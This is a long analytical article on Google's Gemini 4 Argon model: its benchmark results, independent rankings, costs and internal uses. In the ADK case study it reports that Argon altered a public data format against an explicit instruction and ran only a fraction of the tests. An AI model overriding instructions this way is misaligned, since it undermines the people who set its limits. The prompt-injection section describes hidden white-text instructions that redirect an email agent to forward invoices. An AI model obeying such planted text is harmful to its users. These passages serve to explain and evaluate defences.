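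| AutomationBench | Office processes that run across several programs | 51.3 | Opus 5.5 42.5, Astra 41.4 |
| Vals Finance Agent v2 | Financial research | 65.4 | Fable 5.1 about 59 |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | Long legal assignments | 19.6 | Best rival 6.7, Astra 5.4 |
| Agent's Last Exam | Mixed agent and reasoning tasks | 39.5 | Astra 34.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Scientific work at the command line | 57.6 | Astra 68.1 |
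| GraphWalks, 256,000 to 1 million tokens | Tracing links through very long inputs | 84.2 | Astra 71.8 |
| CWE-bench v1 | Repairing security flaws | 68 | Astra 68 |
| Gray Swan prompt injection | Resisting hidden instructions (lower is better) | 0.7 | Astra 8.5 |

Argon also came first on LABBench 2 and RiemannBench. Actu Alt Plus groups both with the science tests, but Astra has the best average in that group.

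### Programming

DeepSWE measures how well an agent handles long, realistic software engineering tasks. The agent has to navigate an unfamiliar codebase, make changes in several places and produce a working program. Argon scored 77.9%, which Google presented as a record. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 49% in July, so if both figures come from the same version of the test, Google gained about 29 points in ten weeks.

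Argon leads Opus 5.5 and Astra by less than four points on DeepSWE, but it loses that lead on the other hard tests. On FrontierSWE, which also tests software engineering, Argon is 10.5 points behind Astra. It trails both models on Terminal-Bench, which requires an agent to work by typing commands into a terminal.

Actu Alt Plus averaged the four coding rows and got 73.3% for Opus 5.5, 71.9% for Astra and 70.6% for Argon. Opus 5.5 must have scored at least 62% on FrontierSWE to reach that average, so Argon was well behind both rivals on that test too. The order of the averages depends on which tests Google included, and Argon would be ahead of Astra without FrontierSWE. Even so, the averages show that the DeepSWE record does not reflect a general lead in programming, which Google had conceded in the summer was a weakness.

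### Office and legal work

Argon won all four tests of office work. One of them, AutomationBench, comes from Zapier, whose software connects other companies' applications. Each task requires an agent to complete a whole process across several business programs, such as reading an order in an email, updating the customer's record and telling the warehouse. Argon scored 51.3%, almost nine points more than the next model, but a business that let it run such processes unsupervised would still see about half of them go wrong.

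The legal test comes from Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. Schenck called this perhaps Argon's most pronounced win, and in relative terms it is, since Argon scored almost three times as much as the best rival. But all the scores were low, which makes the ratio look more impressive. Argon missed about four-fifths of the available marks, so it is far from good enough for a law firm to let it work alone. The Harvey test also accounts for more than three of the 8.3 points by which Argon leads Opus 5.5 in the category average (51.3% to 43.0%).

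### Repairing security flaws

CWE-bench measures whether a model can find and repair security flaws in software. A good repair removes the flaw without breaking the rest of the program. CWE stands for Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of the kinds of mistakes that cause these flaws. In a typical one, a web form passes whatever a visitor types straight to a database, so an attacker can type a command instead of a name.

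Argon scored 68%, level with Astra. According to 华尔街见闻, Google trained Argon specifically to find, confirm and patch flaws on its own. Google emphasised this ability most at the launch, so a tie with a general-purpose rival is a modest result, although IT之家 describes Argon as a clear improvement on Google's earlier defensive model, 3.8 Flash Cyber. IT之家 lists the score without saying whether Google or the test's makers ran the test. This matters more for a tie than for most results, because a small change in the set-up could have put one model ahead.

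CWE-bench covers only defensive cybersecurity. A model that repairs flaws well is probably also good at finding them, which is useful to attackers. But attacking a defended network takes other skills, which Google tested separately with simulated cyberattacks.

### Resistance to hidden instructions

Agents read material that strangers wrote, such as web pages, emails and code comments. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in that material and hopes the agent will follow them. For example, an agent that sorts a user's email might open a message with a line in white text on a white background, telling it to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The model reads this line even though a person would never see it.

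Google reported results on a test from Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The score is the share of attacks that succeed in hijacking the model. Argon scored 0.7%, the lowest of the models compared, and Astra scored 8.5%.

This is one of the most useful results in Google's figures, because a company cannot safely give an agent access to its email unless the agent resists hijacking. But attackers can try repeatedly. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once in about 7% of cases against Argon and 59% against Astra. A hundred attempts would succeed at least once against Argon about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, because an attack that failed once may fail every time, and a skilled attacker learns from failures and changes the wording. The 0.7% figure applies to the attacks in Gray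 Swan's set, and someone who designs new ones for Argon may succeed more often.

### Long documents and video

GraphWalks tests whether a model can use everything in its context window. The prompt contains a very long list of links between points, and the model has to work out which points can be reached from a given start. Each step depends on a link somewhere else in the list, so the model cannot find the answer in a single passage.

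Argon scored 99.7% with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Its score fell to 84.2% between 256,000 and a million tokens, so a model that accepts a million tokens does not necessarily use them all equally well. Astra scored 71.8% at that length, so Argon lost a little over half as many marks as Astra. This advantage is relevant to work on contracts that refer to each other, although contracts are harder than lists of links because their terms can be ambiguous and their clauses can conflict.

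Google also reported 91.7% on LVBench, a test of questions about long videos, which IT之家 lists as the best result so far.

### How many tests Argon won

Press reports credit Argon with 12 to 14 benchmark wins. They describe two different tables, and some count a tie as a win.

| Table | Rows | Outright wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September | 18 | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| 13 October | 19 | 13 | 1 | 5 |

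字母榜 and iGuRu.gr's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) give this breakdown of the September table, and 华尔街见闻 counts the tie in its figure of 13 out of 18. The October breakdown comes from The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an audit by an automated website that uses an Anthropic model as its judge. Actu Alt Plus counts the tie, with Astra on CWE-bench, in its figure of 14 out of 19 for the October table. The row Google added in October was a win, since the numbers of ties and losses stayed the same.

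Mashable reported that Argon had the top score in 14 of 18 results, according to The Stochastic Parrot, and the two agreed on the five results where Argon lost. Fourteen top scores and five losses make 19 results, so Mashable probably miscounted the total.

Argon lost these five rows:

- FrontierSWE, to Astra by 10.5 points
- Terminal-Bench Science, to Astra by 10.5 points
- Terminal-Bench 4.0, to Opus 5.5 by 9 points
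- a test of computer use, in which an agent operates programs as a person would, to Astra
- a test of post-training, the later stages of training that turn a base model into a useful one, to Opus 5.5

iGuRu.gr described the last two only by their kind. Most of the five require an agent to keep working in a technical environment where each step depends on what happened before. Argon did win DeepSWE, which also involves long jobs, so it isn't weak at all such work.

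The number of wins is a poor summary of the table. Argon won DeepSWE, the Vals Index and Vibe Code Bench by less than four points each, while three of its losses were by nine points or more. The rows also overlap, since the Vals Index covers finance, which has its own row, and IT之家 lists GraphWalks at two lengths. If Google had split the command-line tests by length instead, Argon might have had more losses without being any worse.

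### Who produced the numbers

The Stochastic Parrot found that Google itself ran Argon on ten of the 19 rows in the October table. For one of them, DeepSWE, 华尔街见闻 reported that Google calculated Argon's score with an agent program called mini-swe and took the rivals' scores from public leaderboards and the companies' own reports.

Google usually takes its figures for other companies' models from those companies. Google's *Model Evaluation*, the notes on method for the earlier Gemini 3.5 Flash, explains that it does so unless the notes say otherwise. Google's own models get a single attempt at each task, and for small benchmarks Google averages several runs. Counting only the best of several attempts would raise the scores. A model that solves a problem half the time would solve it 94% of the time if it had four attempts. If Google followed the same rules for Argon, its scores are not inflated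 in that way.

The problem with mixing sources is that the numbers in one row can come from different experiments. It is less unfair to OpenAI and Anthropic than it may seem, because they also choose settings to make their models look good.

The agent program is one possible difference. It determines which tools the model can use, how the model receives results and what happens when a command fails. A better program can raise a model's score without any change to the model. 华尔街见闻 described mini-swe as Google's own, but academic researchers also publish a free program called mini-SWE-agent. If Google used that one, outsiders could repeat the run while Argon is available.

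Models can also differ greatly in thinking time and computing power even when each runs at its top setting. Argon's highest setting is called "high" and Astra's is "max", but in tests by Artificial Analysis, Argon on "high" wrote an average of 62,000 tokens per task, more than twice as many as Astra on "max".

Chance also affects the scores. On a test with 100 tasks, a model that solves 75% on average will often score about four points higher or lower in a particular run. Averaging several runs removes some of this variation, but not the part due to the choice of tasks. Luck or differences in software or settings could explain Argon's leads of 1.6 points on Vibe Code Bench and 3.7 points on DeepSWE. They are much less likely to explain its 12-point lead on GraphWalks, or its losses of about ten points on FrontierSWE and Terminal-Bench.

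Outsiders can check some rows. The Vals Index leaderboard gives Argon 68.90%, the same as Google's figure.

### Which tests and which rivals

Dartmouth's *AI Model Benchmark Comparison* points out that each developer decides which benchmarks to run and which results to release. This makes a true comparison difficult. Four rows in Google's table cover office work, one of Argon's selling points, and Argon came first in all four. Argon would have looked worse in a table built around scientific work at the command line.

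Google's table includes five tests that Gemini 4 Argon lost. Two of them are among the four coding tests, and customers already had doubts about the model's coding. Including these losses makes the table more credible, but nobody outside Google knows which other tests the company ran and left out.

The Stochastic Parrot noticed that Google's October table has no column for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was second on the Vals Index. Schenck wrote on 30 September that Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had both come out in the previous few days. Google could hardly have included them in its first table, but it had almost two weeks before it published the second.

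Leaving Sonnet 5.5 out of the table made no difference on the Vals Index, where it scored 67.04%, practically the same as Opus 5.5's 67.0%. Argon leads both by 1.9 points. A missing model could have changed the winner on another close row, such as Vibe Code Bench. Google also chose only three rivals for the table, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, although xAI and Meta had better models on sale than Google as recently as August.

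The comparison was also soon out of date, because Google had replaced Argon with Neon in its own Gemini app by 19 November (Constantin, 2026, *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*).

### Training towards the test

A developer can prepare a model for a benchmark by training it on similar tasks, even if the benchmark's questions never appear in the training data. This is more defensible than training on the questions themselves. Google trained Argon to patch security flaws, for example, so it should do better on tests of that skill. The improvement is real, but it may not carry over to different kinds of work.

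字母榜's headline called Argon a 做题家, roughly a person who excels at exams, and said it was less good at getting work done. The article cited Argon's uneven scores as evidence. Its results on DeepSWE and FrontierSWE fit that description, since a model trained for one kind of programming test might do well on it and fall behind on another. They fit equally well if the two tests require different skills. Google's table gives only final scores, which are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Fresh tasks that Google could not have seen during training would be a better check.

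## Independent rankings

Outside testers placed Argon among the leading models when Google announced it. It came first on the Vals Index by a small margin and tied with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Four weeks later, Artificial Analysis switched to harder tests, on which Argon is about seven points behind Astra. Google's Carbon reached first place on the Artificial Analysis index in late October.

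### How Artificial Analysis builds its score

Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself and uses the same prompts and grading rules for every model. Google therefore had no say in which tests counted or how the rivals were set up. In the version current at Argon's release, ten evaluations had these weights:

| Kind of work | Evaluations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Office work by agents | AA-Briefcase (15%), GDPval-AA (10%), AutomationBench-AA (5%) | 30% |
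| Programming | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%), SciCode (10%) | 20% |
| Hard academic questions | Humanity's Last Exam (10%), CritPt, a physics test (10%) | 20% |
| Long documents | GDP.pdf (10%), AA-LCR (5%) | 15% |
| Facts from memory | AA-Omniscience (15%) | 15% |

Automatic tests grade most of the programming, and language models grade most of the written work. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates business projects that last several weeks, the judges are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Using judges from several companies limits, but may not eliminate, the advantage a company gets if its models give higher scores to writing in their own style.

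The score does not measure how reliable Google's service is. Artificial Analysis resends a failed request up to 30 times, so a fault that would stop a customer's agent halfway through a job hardly affects the score.

### Argon's result at release

Artificial Analysis concluded that Google was again one of the top three laboratories. At its highest thinking setting, "high", Argon scored 53, the same as Astra and one point more than OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol. It was 23 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12 ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 also scored 53, according to 凤凰网's *Gemini 4发布！性价比“斩杀”GPT-6和Opus 5.5，重回御三家* (2026).

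Argon ranks eighth among the 223 models in its price range, out of 687 that Artificial Analysis covers. Artificial Analysis lists each thinking setting of a model separately, so the seven entries above Argon may not be seven different models, though eighth place sounds worse than a tie with Astra.

The individual tests partly confirm Google's own results. Argon got 57% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, close to the 57.4% that Google reported. But Claude Opus 5.5 got 60%, compared with 66.4% in Google's table, which reduces Argon's deficit from nine points to three. Artificial Analysis ran all the models with the same agent program, and the higher figure for Opus may come from a different program. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Google left out of its table, did best with 64%, and Astra got 59%. The test has 66 tasks, each worth 1.5 points, so Argon trails Astra by little more than one task.

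Argon came first on AutomationBench-AA with 78%, seven points ahead of Sonnet 5.5. Google reported 51.3% on Zapier's version of the test. Artificial Analysis uses a private set of 657 tasks and gives partial credit. An agent that completes three of four objectives gets 75% for the task, or nothing if it breaks something it was supposed to leave alone. Partial credit probably accounts for much of the difference between the scores. The lower score is more relevant to a business that needs the whole process to work.

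Presentation was Argon's clear weakness on AA-Briefcase. Argon met 65% of the specific requirements in the tasks, the highest share Artificial Analysis had recorded, but its reports looked less professional than those of its rivals. Judges compared pairs of reports, and Artificial Analysis converted their choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Argon's rating was 1576 for the quality of its analysis but only 1308 for presentation. Four weeks later, Carbon's presentation rating was 293 points higher than Argon's. By the usual Elo formula, the judges would prefer Carbon's presentation about 84% of the time.

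### The hallucination rate

A model hallucinates when it presents something false as fact. AA-Omniscience tests this with factual questions that the model has to answer from memory. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* explains that the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals, rather than by all responses. Argon's rate was 15%, the lowest of any model with at least 45 points on the index, while Astra's was 51%.

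The published rates and accuracy scores give these approximate results for every 100 questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 50 | 8 | 42 | 15% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 19 | 18 | 51% |

Argon answered correctly less often than Astra, but it usually declined to answer when it didn't know. A model can lower its rate of wrong answers by declining more often, without knowing more. For example, a model that answers one easy question correctly and declines the other 99 has a rate of 0%.

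For this reason Artificial Analysis also calculates a net score, which adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Argon scored 42 and Astra 43. For every 100 questions, Astra gives 13 more correct answers than Argon and about 11 more wrong ones, so Argon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. That is likely in law or medicine, where a confident mistake can do serious harm.

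Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate was 88% in late 2025. The rate fell by 38 percentage points with Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, and by about another 35 with Argon. Accuracy also fell by five points with Argon, so the model seems to have become more willing to decline questions rather than more knowledgeable.

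The low rate also helped Argon on the overall index, where it counts for 5%. Argon's 36-point advantage over Astra on this measure added 1.8 points to its index score. Without it, Argon would have scored about 51 and Astra about 53.

Artificial Analysis later revised the test by removing easy questions, adding new ones and correcting errors. Argon's rate on the revised test is 4%, still the lowest of any model, and its accuracy is 48%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). This rate can't be compared with the earlier one because the questions changed. Neither rate measures how often Argon makes things up when it summarises a document or reports on its own work, because the test doesn't include those tasks.

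### Why 53 and 61 are not comparable

Neon scored 61 on the Intelligence Index in November, eight points more than Argon, but the scores are not directly comparable because Artificial Analysis had announced version 5 of the index, with new tests and new weights, on 27 October. Such changes can greatly affect a model's score. Gemini 3.1 Pro led the index with 57 points in February but had only 30 by September, although the model was the same.

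Version 5 gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis added two tests that count for 15% each: FrontierCode, in which an agent must write code changes good enough for a real software project to accept, and Terminal-Bench Science. It dropped four other tests, including the long-document test AA-LCR. For the first time, most of the index uses private tasks, which developers cannot easily train on.

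The new version was worse for Argon. Carbon scored 59 on 28 October, nine points more than Argon, so Argon had about 50. Astra now has 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. Argon and Astra tied in September but are now about seven points apart. The exact gap is uncertain because Artificial Analysis regraded the physics test in November. Carbon's score is now 60, and Argon's could also have changed by a point or so.

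Astra scores 52 points at its "medium" setting, which uses a third as many output tokens as "max". Argon at its highest setting therefore appears to be slightly behind Astra at "medium".

The result fits the accusation that Google had trained Argon to pass exams, since Argon did worse once more of the questions were private. But the new version also gives more weight to work that Argon was already known to be bad at. In Google's table, Argon scored 10.5 points lower than Astra on Terminal-Bench Science, and a gap of that size would account for about 1.6 of the seven points on the index. Terminal-Bench Science is a public test, so private questions can't explain that part. Settling the matter would require comparing results on the old and new tests one by one.

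### Price per token and cost per task

Argon's introductory price per token was a fifth of Astra's, but a typical task on the index cost 61% as much as with Astra. Artificial Analysis calculates the cost per task from all the tokens a model uses, including its chain of thought and cached input, and gives each test the same weight as in the index. Astra's prices in the table come from Artificial Analysis (2026). The split between output and input follows from the published totals.

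| | Argon until 30 November | Argon from 1 December | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input price, per million tokens | $2 | $4 | $10 |
| Output price, per million tokens | $10 | $20 | $50 |
| Output tokens per task | 62,000 | 62,000 | 27,000 |
| Cost of output | $0.62 | $1.24 | $1.35 |
| Cost of input, including cached input | $1.37 | $2.74 | $1.91 |
| Cost per task | $1.99 | $3.98 | $3.26 |

Argon wrote more than twice as many tokens as Astra, which used up much of its price advantage. Even at the December price, Argon's output costs slightly less than Astra's, so Argon is now more expensive because of its input. If the two models had the same share of cached input, Argon must have processed at least 3.6 times as much input per task as Astra. It probably took more steps, each of which adds input. Less of its input may also have been cached.

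Argon's relative cost also depends on the model it is compared with. At release, Argon cost 2.7 times as much per task as GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored only one point lower. Sol therefore cost about $0.74 per task, and Argon's December price is more than five times that. Fable 5.1, by contrast, cost about $8 per task, judging by Astra, which matched its score for about 40% of the cost.

The tasks in version 5 are more expensive, so the current cost figures are higher for every model. The costs below are at full price. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives the costs for Neon and the latest score for Carbon.

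| Model and setting | Score on version 5 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Neon, xhigh | 61 | $6.44 |
| Carbon, high | 60 | $7.76 |
| Neon, high | 60 | Less than $3.88 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 57 | $6.24 |
| Argon, high | About 50 | $7.68 |

At the price charged since December, Argon costs $7.68 per task on the current tests, 23% more than Astra, and scores clearly lower. It would have cost $3.84 during the discount. Neon at its "high" setting now scores higher than Argon for about half the money, so cost is no longer a reason to choose Argon.

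### The Vals Index

Argon's best overall result came from Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work. Argon scored 68.90% on the company's index of finance, coding, legal and tax tasks, compared with 67.04% for Sonnet 5.5. The 1.9-point lead is meaningful only if it is larger than the error in the scores.

The Stochastic Parrot gives no margin of error for either score, but Vals AI publishes margins. Those in its *Gemini 3 Pro (11/25)* (2025) range from 0.29 to 5.30 points, depending on the test. If the scores for Argon and Sonnet 5.5 have equal margins and independent errors, the margin on the difference between them is about 1.4 times as large. The lead would then exceed that margin only if each score's own margin were under about 1.3 points. Six of the twelve margins for Gemini 3 Pro are that small.

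The error could be smaller than this, because errors on individual tests partly cancel out in an average. Both models also faced the same tasks, so an unusually hard set would have hurt both. Argon may well have been the best model on this index, but the margins of error for Gemini 3 Pro are too wide to be sure. It is safer to say that Argon and Sonnet 5.5 were about equally good.

Google's Neon was second on the index in November, according to AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026), an automated summary of Google's announcement. Argon had dropped to third or lower, unless it was first.

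### Other evaluators

The day after its general release, Argon was fifth in the overall ranking of Agent Arena, which compares models as agents. 凤凰网 reported that it was just behind Astra and just ahead of Sonnet 5.5. Agent Arena also ranks models in separate categories, and AiSeek put Neon second in steerability, which is how well a model follows direction. A model's rank doesn't measure the gap between it and the others, so Argon could have been almost level with the leader or far behind.

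Neither METR nor Epoch AI appears to have published a result for Argon. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, estimates how long a software task can be, measured by the time it takes a skilled person, before a model fails half the time. An estimate for Argon would have been especially useful because the model did well on some long programming jobs and badly on others. Epoch AI, a research institute, tests models on very hard mathematics and combines many benchmarks into its own index, which would have been another check on the Artificial Analysis score.

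Artificial Analysis has a separate index for coding agents, in which each model works inside a programming tool such as Google's Antigravity, but its article on Argon's release gives no score on that index. Carbon came second there in October with 59 points, three behind Opus 5.5.

### How far Google caught up

In early September the best models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, Fable 5.1 and Astra, had 53 points, and three models with freely downloadable weights had 42 or more. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google's strongest model just before Argon, had 41. Argon closed the 12-point gap with the leaders in one release. SemiAnalysis had declared in August that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory, but that description was not reasonable after Argon.

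But Argon matched rivals that were already on sale. OpenAI had released Astra on 3 September, 27 days before Google announced Argon and 40 days before most customers could use it. On the September index, Google was therefore about a month behind. On version 5, Argon scored below Astra, and Google passed Astra only with Carbon, 55 days after Astra's release.

Argon also had more competition in office work than the tie with Astra suggests. In late October, xAI's Grok 4.7, Meta's Muse Wonder and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, all scored higher on AA-Briefcase than Carbon, which was itself 126 Elo points ahead of Argon. Google was therefore outside the top three laboratories on this test, which counts for 15% of the index, although it was in the top three overall.

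Carbon took first place on the index on 28 October but did not go on general sale until 10 November. By 18 November, Artificial Analysis ranked Neon third, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so customers could buy the top-ranked model from Google for eight days at most. Google closed most of the gap with Argon, but it could compete for first place only after Carbon and Neon.

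## Use inside Google: engineering and science

Riley (2026) reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that thousands of Google employees were already using Argon on the day it was announced. Google published figures on their work in September and October. The best documented is a speed-up of the Agent Development Kit (ADK), Google's free software for building agents. A reported 35% rise in agent-written code covers the most people but has the weakest evidence.

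| Work | Google's figure | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers using Argon in Antigravity | Over 35% more agent-written submissions, nearly a third fewer rollbacks | None known |
| Chrome refactoring | Weeks instead of months | Chromium's code is public |
| Data-centre memory | Over 300 TiB freed | None known |
| libgav1 video decoder | 2.7 times as fast as an earlier version in Rust | The original decoder is public |
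| Agent Development Kit | 40% less session preparation time, 21% faster imports | Code, tests and a detailed account |
| xTB chemistry package | 2.3 times as fast | Code in the project's repository |
| Gemma 4 E2B language model | 2.85 times as fast | The model and the software that runs it are public |
| AlphaQubit | Nearly twice the throughput | None known |
| Quantum arcsine routine | Over 100 times cheaper than a standard method | Probably a paper |
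| Grad's conjecture | A broader class of counterexamples | Several papers, but Argon's part is unclear |
| Enzyme design | Five active designs | None known |
| Robot throwing game | Seven hits in a row | None known |

### More agent-written code

Software engineers who used Argon in Google's Antigravity program increased their "agentic" submissions (changes added to the company's shared code) by more than 35% and reduced rollbacks by nearly a third, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model*. A rollback undoes a submitted change, usually because it broke something.

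The second figure has two possible meanings. If the number of rollbacks fell by a third while submissions rose by 35%, the share of changes that engineers had to undo fell by about half. If that share fell by a third, the number of rollbacks fell by only about 10%. Either would be an improvement, since more submissions with the same failure rate would have meant more rollbacks.

Neither figure shows that the engineers got more done. The first counts only code that agents wrote, so it rises when an engineer hands an agent ten changes she would otherwise have typed herself, even though she produces nothing extra. It also counts a spelling fix as much as a fix for a security flaw.

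The comparison has no control group either. Engineers who take up a new tool early may be keener on agents than their colleagues, and their use of agents may have been rising anyway. Antigravity could also have improved in the same weeks. Faults can take months to surface, so if Google compared rollbacks of Argon's recent changes with rollbacks of older ones, Argon's changes had less time to fail.

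Google is stricter when it tests its servers. In an article on infrastructure experiments, Google recommends comparing a test group with a control group that has the same mix of machines. When the mix differed in just two clusters, the results shifted by 0.2% to 0.3%, enough to invalidate any improvement smaller than 1%. An error of that size would not matter for a 35% rise, but engineers differ far more than servers do. A comparable test of Argon would give it to randomly chosen teams, keep the rest on an older model, and compare the projects each group finished.

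### The Chrome refactoring

The Chrome team used Argon to refactor (reorganise without changing what the code does) part of Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is based. About 6 million of Chromium's 40 million lines are in one old folder, which iMagazine's *Google prezentuje model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes as a folder of browser features. The code that handles web pages had become intertwined with the code in that folder.

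Ties of this kind build up when one part of a program relies on details of another. A feature might be written on the assumption that every page sits in a tab of an ordinary window. If the browser moves the page to a side panel, the feature looks for a tab that isn't there, and the browser may crash. Reloading the page there avoids the problem, but the user can lose a half-finished form.

To separate the two parts, a programmer has to find every place where the page code depends on the folder. The programmer moves some code out and elsewhere replaces a direct connection with a narrow interface, a short list of requests one part can send to the other, and updates all the code that used the old connection. Each step is simple, but missing one can break a feature that seems unrelated. This work suits an agent that can keep searching a large codebase for weeks.

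iMagazine reported that the work touched hundreds of files and took several weeks. The 6 million lines are therefore the whole folder, and Argon changed only a small part of it.

Neither iMagazine nor *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* describes how the team checked the result. The obvious test of refactored code is whether everything that worked before still works. Chromium also normally requires a reviewer to approve each change and automatic tests to pass before it goes in. But those tests cover only behaviour that somebody thought to test, and faults that depend on the exact moment a page moves are hard to catch.

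Google said that live pages will be able to move between tabs, side panels and floating windows without reloading, so a video could keep playing as the user drags it out of its tab. Google also said that the change eliminates a category of crashes. As of October, Google had not yet delivered the ability to move pages this way.

The "months" in "months of work in weeks" is an estimate, since no second team did the job by hand. The claim also omits how many engineers supervised the agents and reviewed their changes. Outsiders could learn much from Chromium's public history if Google identified those changes.

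### An overnight run on the Agent Development Kit

The ADK case is more informative because *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) includes the prompts, the failures and a link to the final code. The three Google employees asked Argon to remove noticeable delays from the kit, which has about 205,000 lines of Python. They also asked it to add tests for every change and to leave the public interface, which other people's programs depend on, unchanged.

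The first attempt lasted about two hours. Argon wrote a benchmark within seven minutes and spent 70 minutes measuring and reading before it edited the kit's code. It found real bottlenecks but altered a public data format, despite an instruction in the prompt to leave the public interface alone. It ran only 216 of the nearly 17,000 tests.

For the second attempt, the engineers put the team's coding guidelines in the repository and turned on a mode that keeps an agent working until it reaches its goal. Argon ran unattended for 11 hours and measured four workloads, including a 200-step conversation and an application with 20 cooperating agents. Three minutes before the end, while checking its own changes, it found a bug in one of them and reran all 16,892 tests.

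Argon proposed six optimisations across 32 files. The engineers accepted two and rejected four.

With one accepted change, the kit copies only the parts of a conversation's record that a program asks for. Previously, it copied the whole record every time a program read it, then discarded the other parts. The other change delays loading large components, such as those for live audio and video, until a program needs them.

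The first change cut the time the kit needs to prepare a session by about 40%, after both 50 and 150 turns of conversation. The second made the kit load 21% faster. The post's summary that Argon made the kit "40% faster in long sessions" is misleading, because the 40% applies only to the kit's own preparation before it calls a model, which is usually a small part of the wait. If preparation takes 50 milliseconds and the model takes five seconds to reply, the user waits 20 milliseconds less, or 0.4%.

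Anyone can check this result without trusting Google by running the old and new versions on the same computer. Argon's pull request passed every test, but the reviewers turned down two-thirds of the ideas in it, which a count of submissions wouldn't show. They may have rejected ideas that contained no errors, because a small gain in speed isn't always worth code that is harder to maintain.

### Faster chemistry and language models

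xTB is a free program that uses a fast approximation of quantum mechanics to calculate how molecules behave. Chemists use it to find a molecule's most stable shape, and to search for conformers, the different shapes a molecule can take when its bonds rotate. Argon's changes made the prediction of three-dimensional structures 2.3 times as fast and the conformer search 1.8 times as fast, iMagazine reported. A search that took an hour would now take 33 minutes. According to iMagazine, the changes are in the project's own repository, so chemists can time them on the molecules they study, where the gain may be larger or smaller.

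Gemma 4 E2B is one of Google's small language models with freely downloadable weights. Argon optimised it for vLLM, a free program for running such models, and raised its output on Nvidia's A100 chips from about 37,900 tokens a second to more than 108,000, the 2.85-fold gain that Google advertised. The faster version produced exactly the same tokens, which matters because the easiest way to speed up a language model is to make its calculations less precise, and that can make its answers worse.

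Rates that high normally come from serving many requests at once, so a single user might not see an answer appear 2.85 times as fast. Results on newer chips could also differ. iMagazine mentions a public repository for xTB but not for the Gemma changes. Without the changed code, others can measure the original speed but not the improvement.

### Memory savings and old code

Google's data centres continuously record how much memory each program uses. Teams of Argon agents searched these records for waste and proposed code changes, according to 凤凰网's *Gemini 4震撼发布，已实现RSI？* (2026). The changes have freed more than 300 tebibytes (TiB) of memory, and the article puts the eventual saving at 500 to 1,024 TiB.

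Three hundred TiB is the memory of 600 servers with 512 GiB each, which is useful but probably a very small share of what Google owns. 凤凰网 estimates the savings at tens of millions of dollars. At an assumed price of $10 per gigabyte, the memory freed so far would cost about $3.3 million, and the amount in the highest projection about $11 million. The estimate could therefore be right only if memory prices were much higher or Google also saved a lot on electricity and other equipment.

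Freed memory is a better measure than submitted code because it is a result rather than an activity, and Google can read it directly from its machines. But it doesn't show how much memory Google's engineers would have saved with the same records and an older model.

Argon's largest programming job is translating old C and C++ code into Rust. C and C++ programs can read or write memory that doesn't belong to them, a common cause of security flaws. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could do this. The projects range from libraries of tens of thousands of lines to the more than 800,000 lines of Zircon, the core of Google's Fuchsia operating system. Riley described the Zircon work as still in progress, which is more plausible for an operating system's core than the claim in 凤凰网's headline that Argon had already rewritten the 800,000 lines.

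Antipov (2026) reported in *Google родил терминатора для переписывания легаси* that Google puts the new code through automatic and manual checks, emulation and ordinary review before using it. These steps are needed because the compiler looks for only some kinds of error. Dariusz Hałas, a columnist for iMagazine, warned against treating memory safety as proof that a program's logic is correct. If Argon reversed a permission check during translation, so that the check admitted the programs it should block, the Rust compiler would still accept the code.

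Correctness was easier to check for libgav1, Google's open-source video decoder. The agents started from an existing Rust version and replaced 32,000 lines of its most speed-critical code, which used special instructions to process several numbers at once. They repeatedly ran speed tests, studied the compiler's output, and looked for plain, safe Rust that the compiler could turn into equally fast instructions. The new version is 2.7 times as fast as the old Rust one and produces identical video output.

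The 2.7-fold gain is relative to a slow starting point. Antipov wrote that the new version comes close to the speed of the optimised C++ decoder, so a user who switches from C++ would gain safety but not speed. Coming close is still an achievement, because lost speed is a common reason for keeping old code.

### Quantum computing

Google's quantum researchers used Argon to work on software for their machines, including AlphaQubit, an AI system that finds errors in quantum computers. Qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, are easily disturbed, so the machine measures them repeatedly and a decoder such as AlphaQubit works out from the measurements what went wrong. A decoder that is too slow falls further behind with every round of measurements. Argon translated a version of AlphaQubit that isn't available outside Google into a single program optimised for the chip it runs on, which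 nearly doubled the rate at which it can process measurements.

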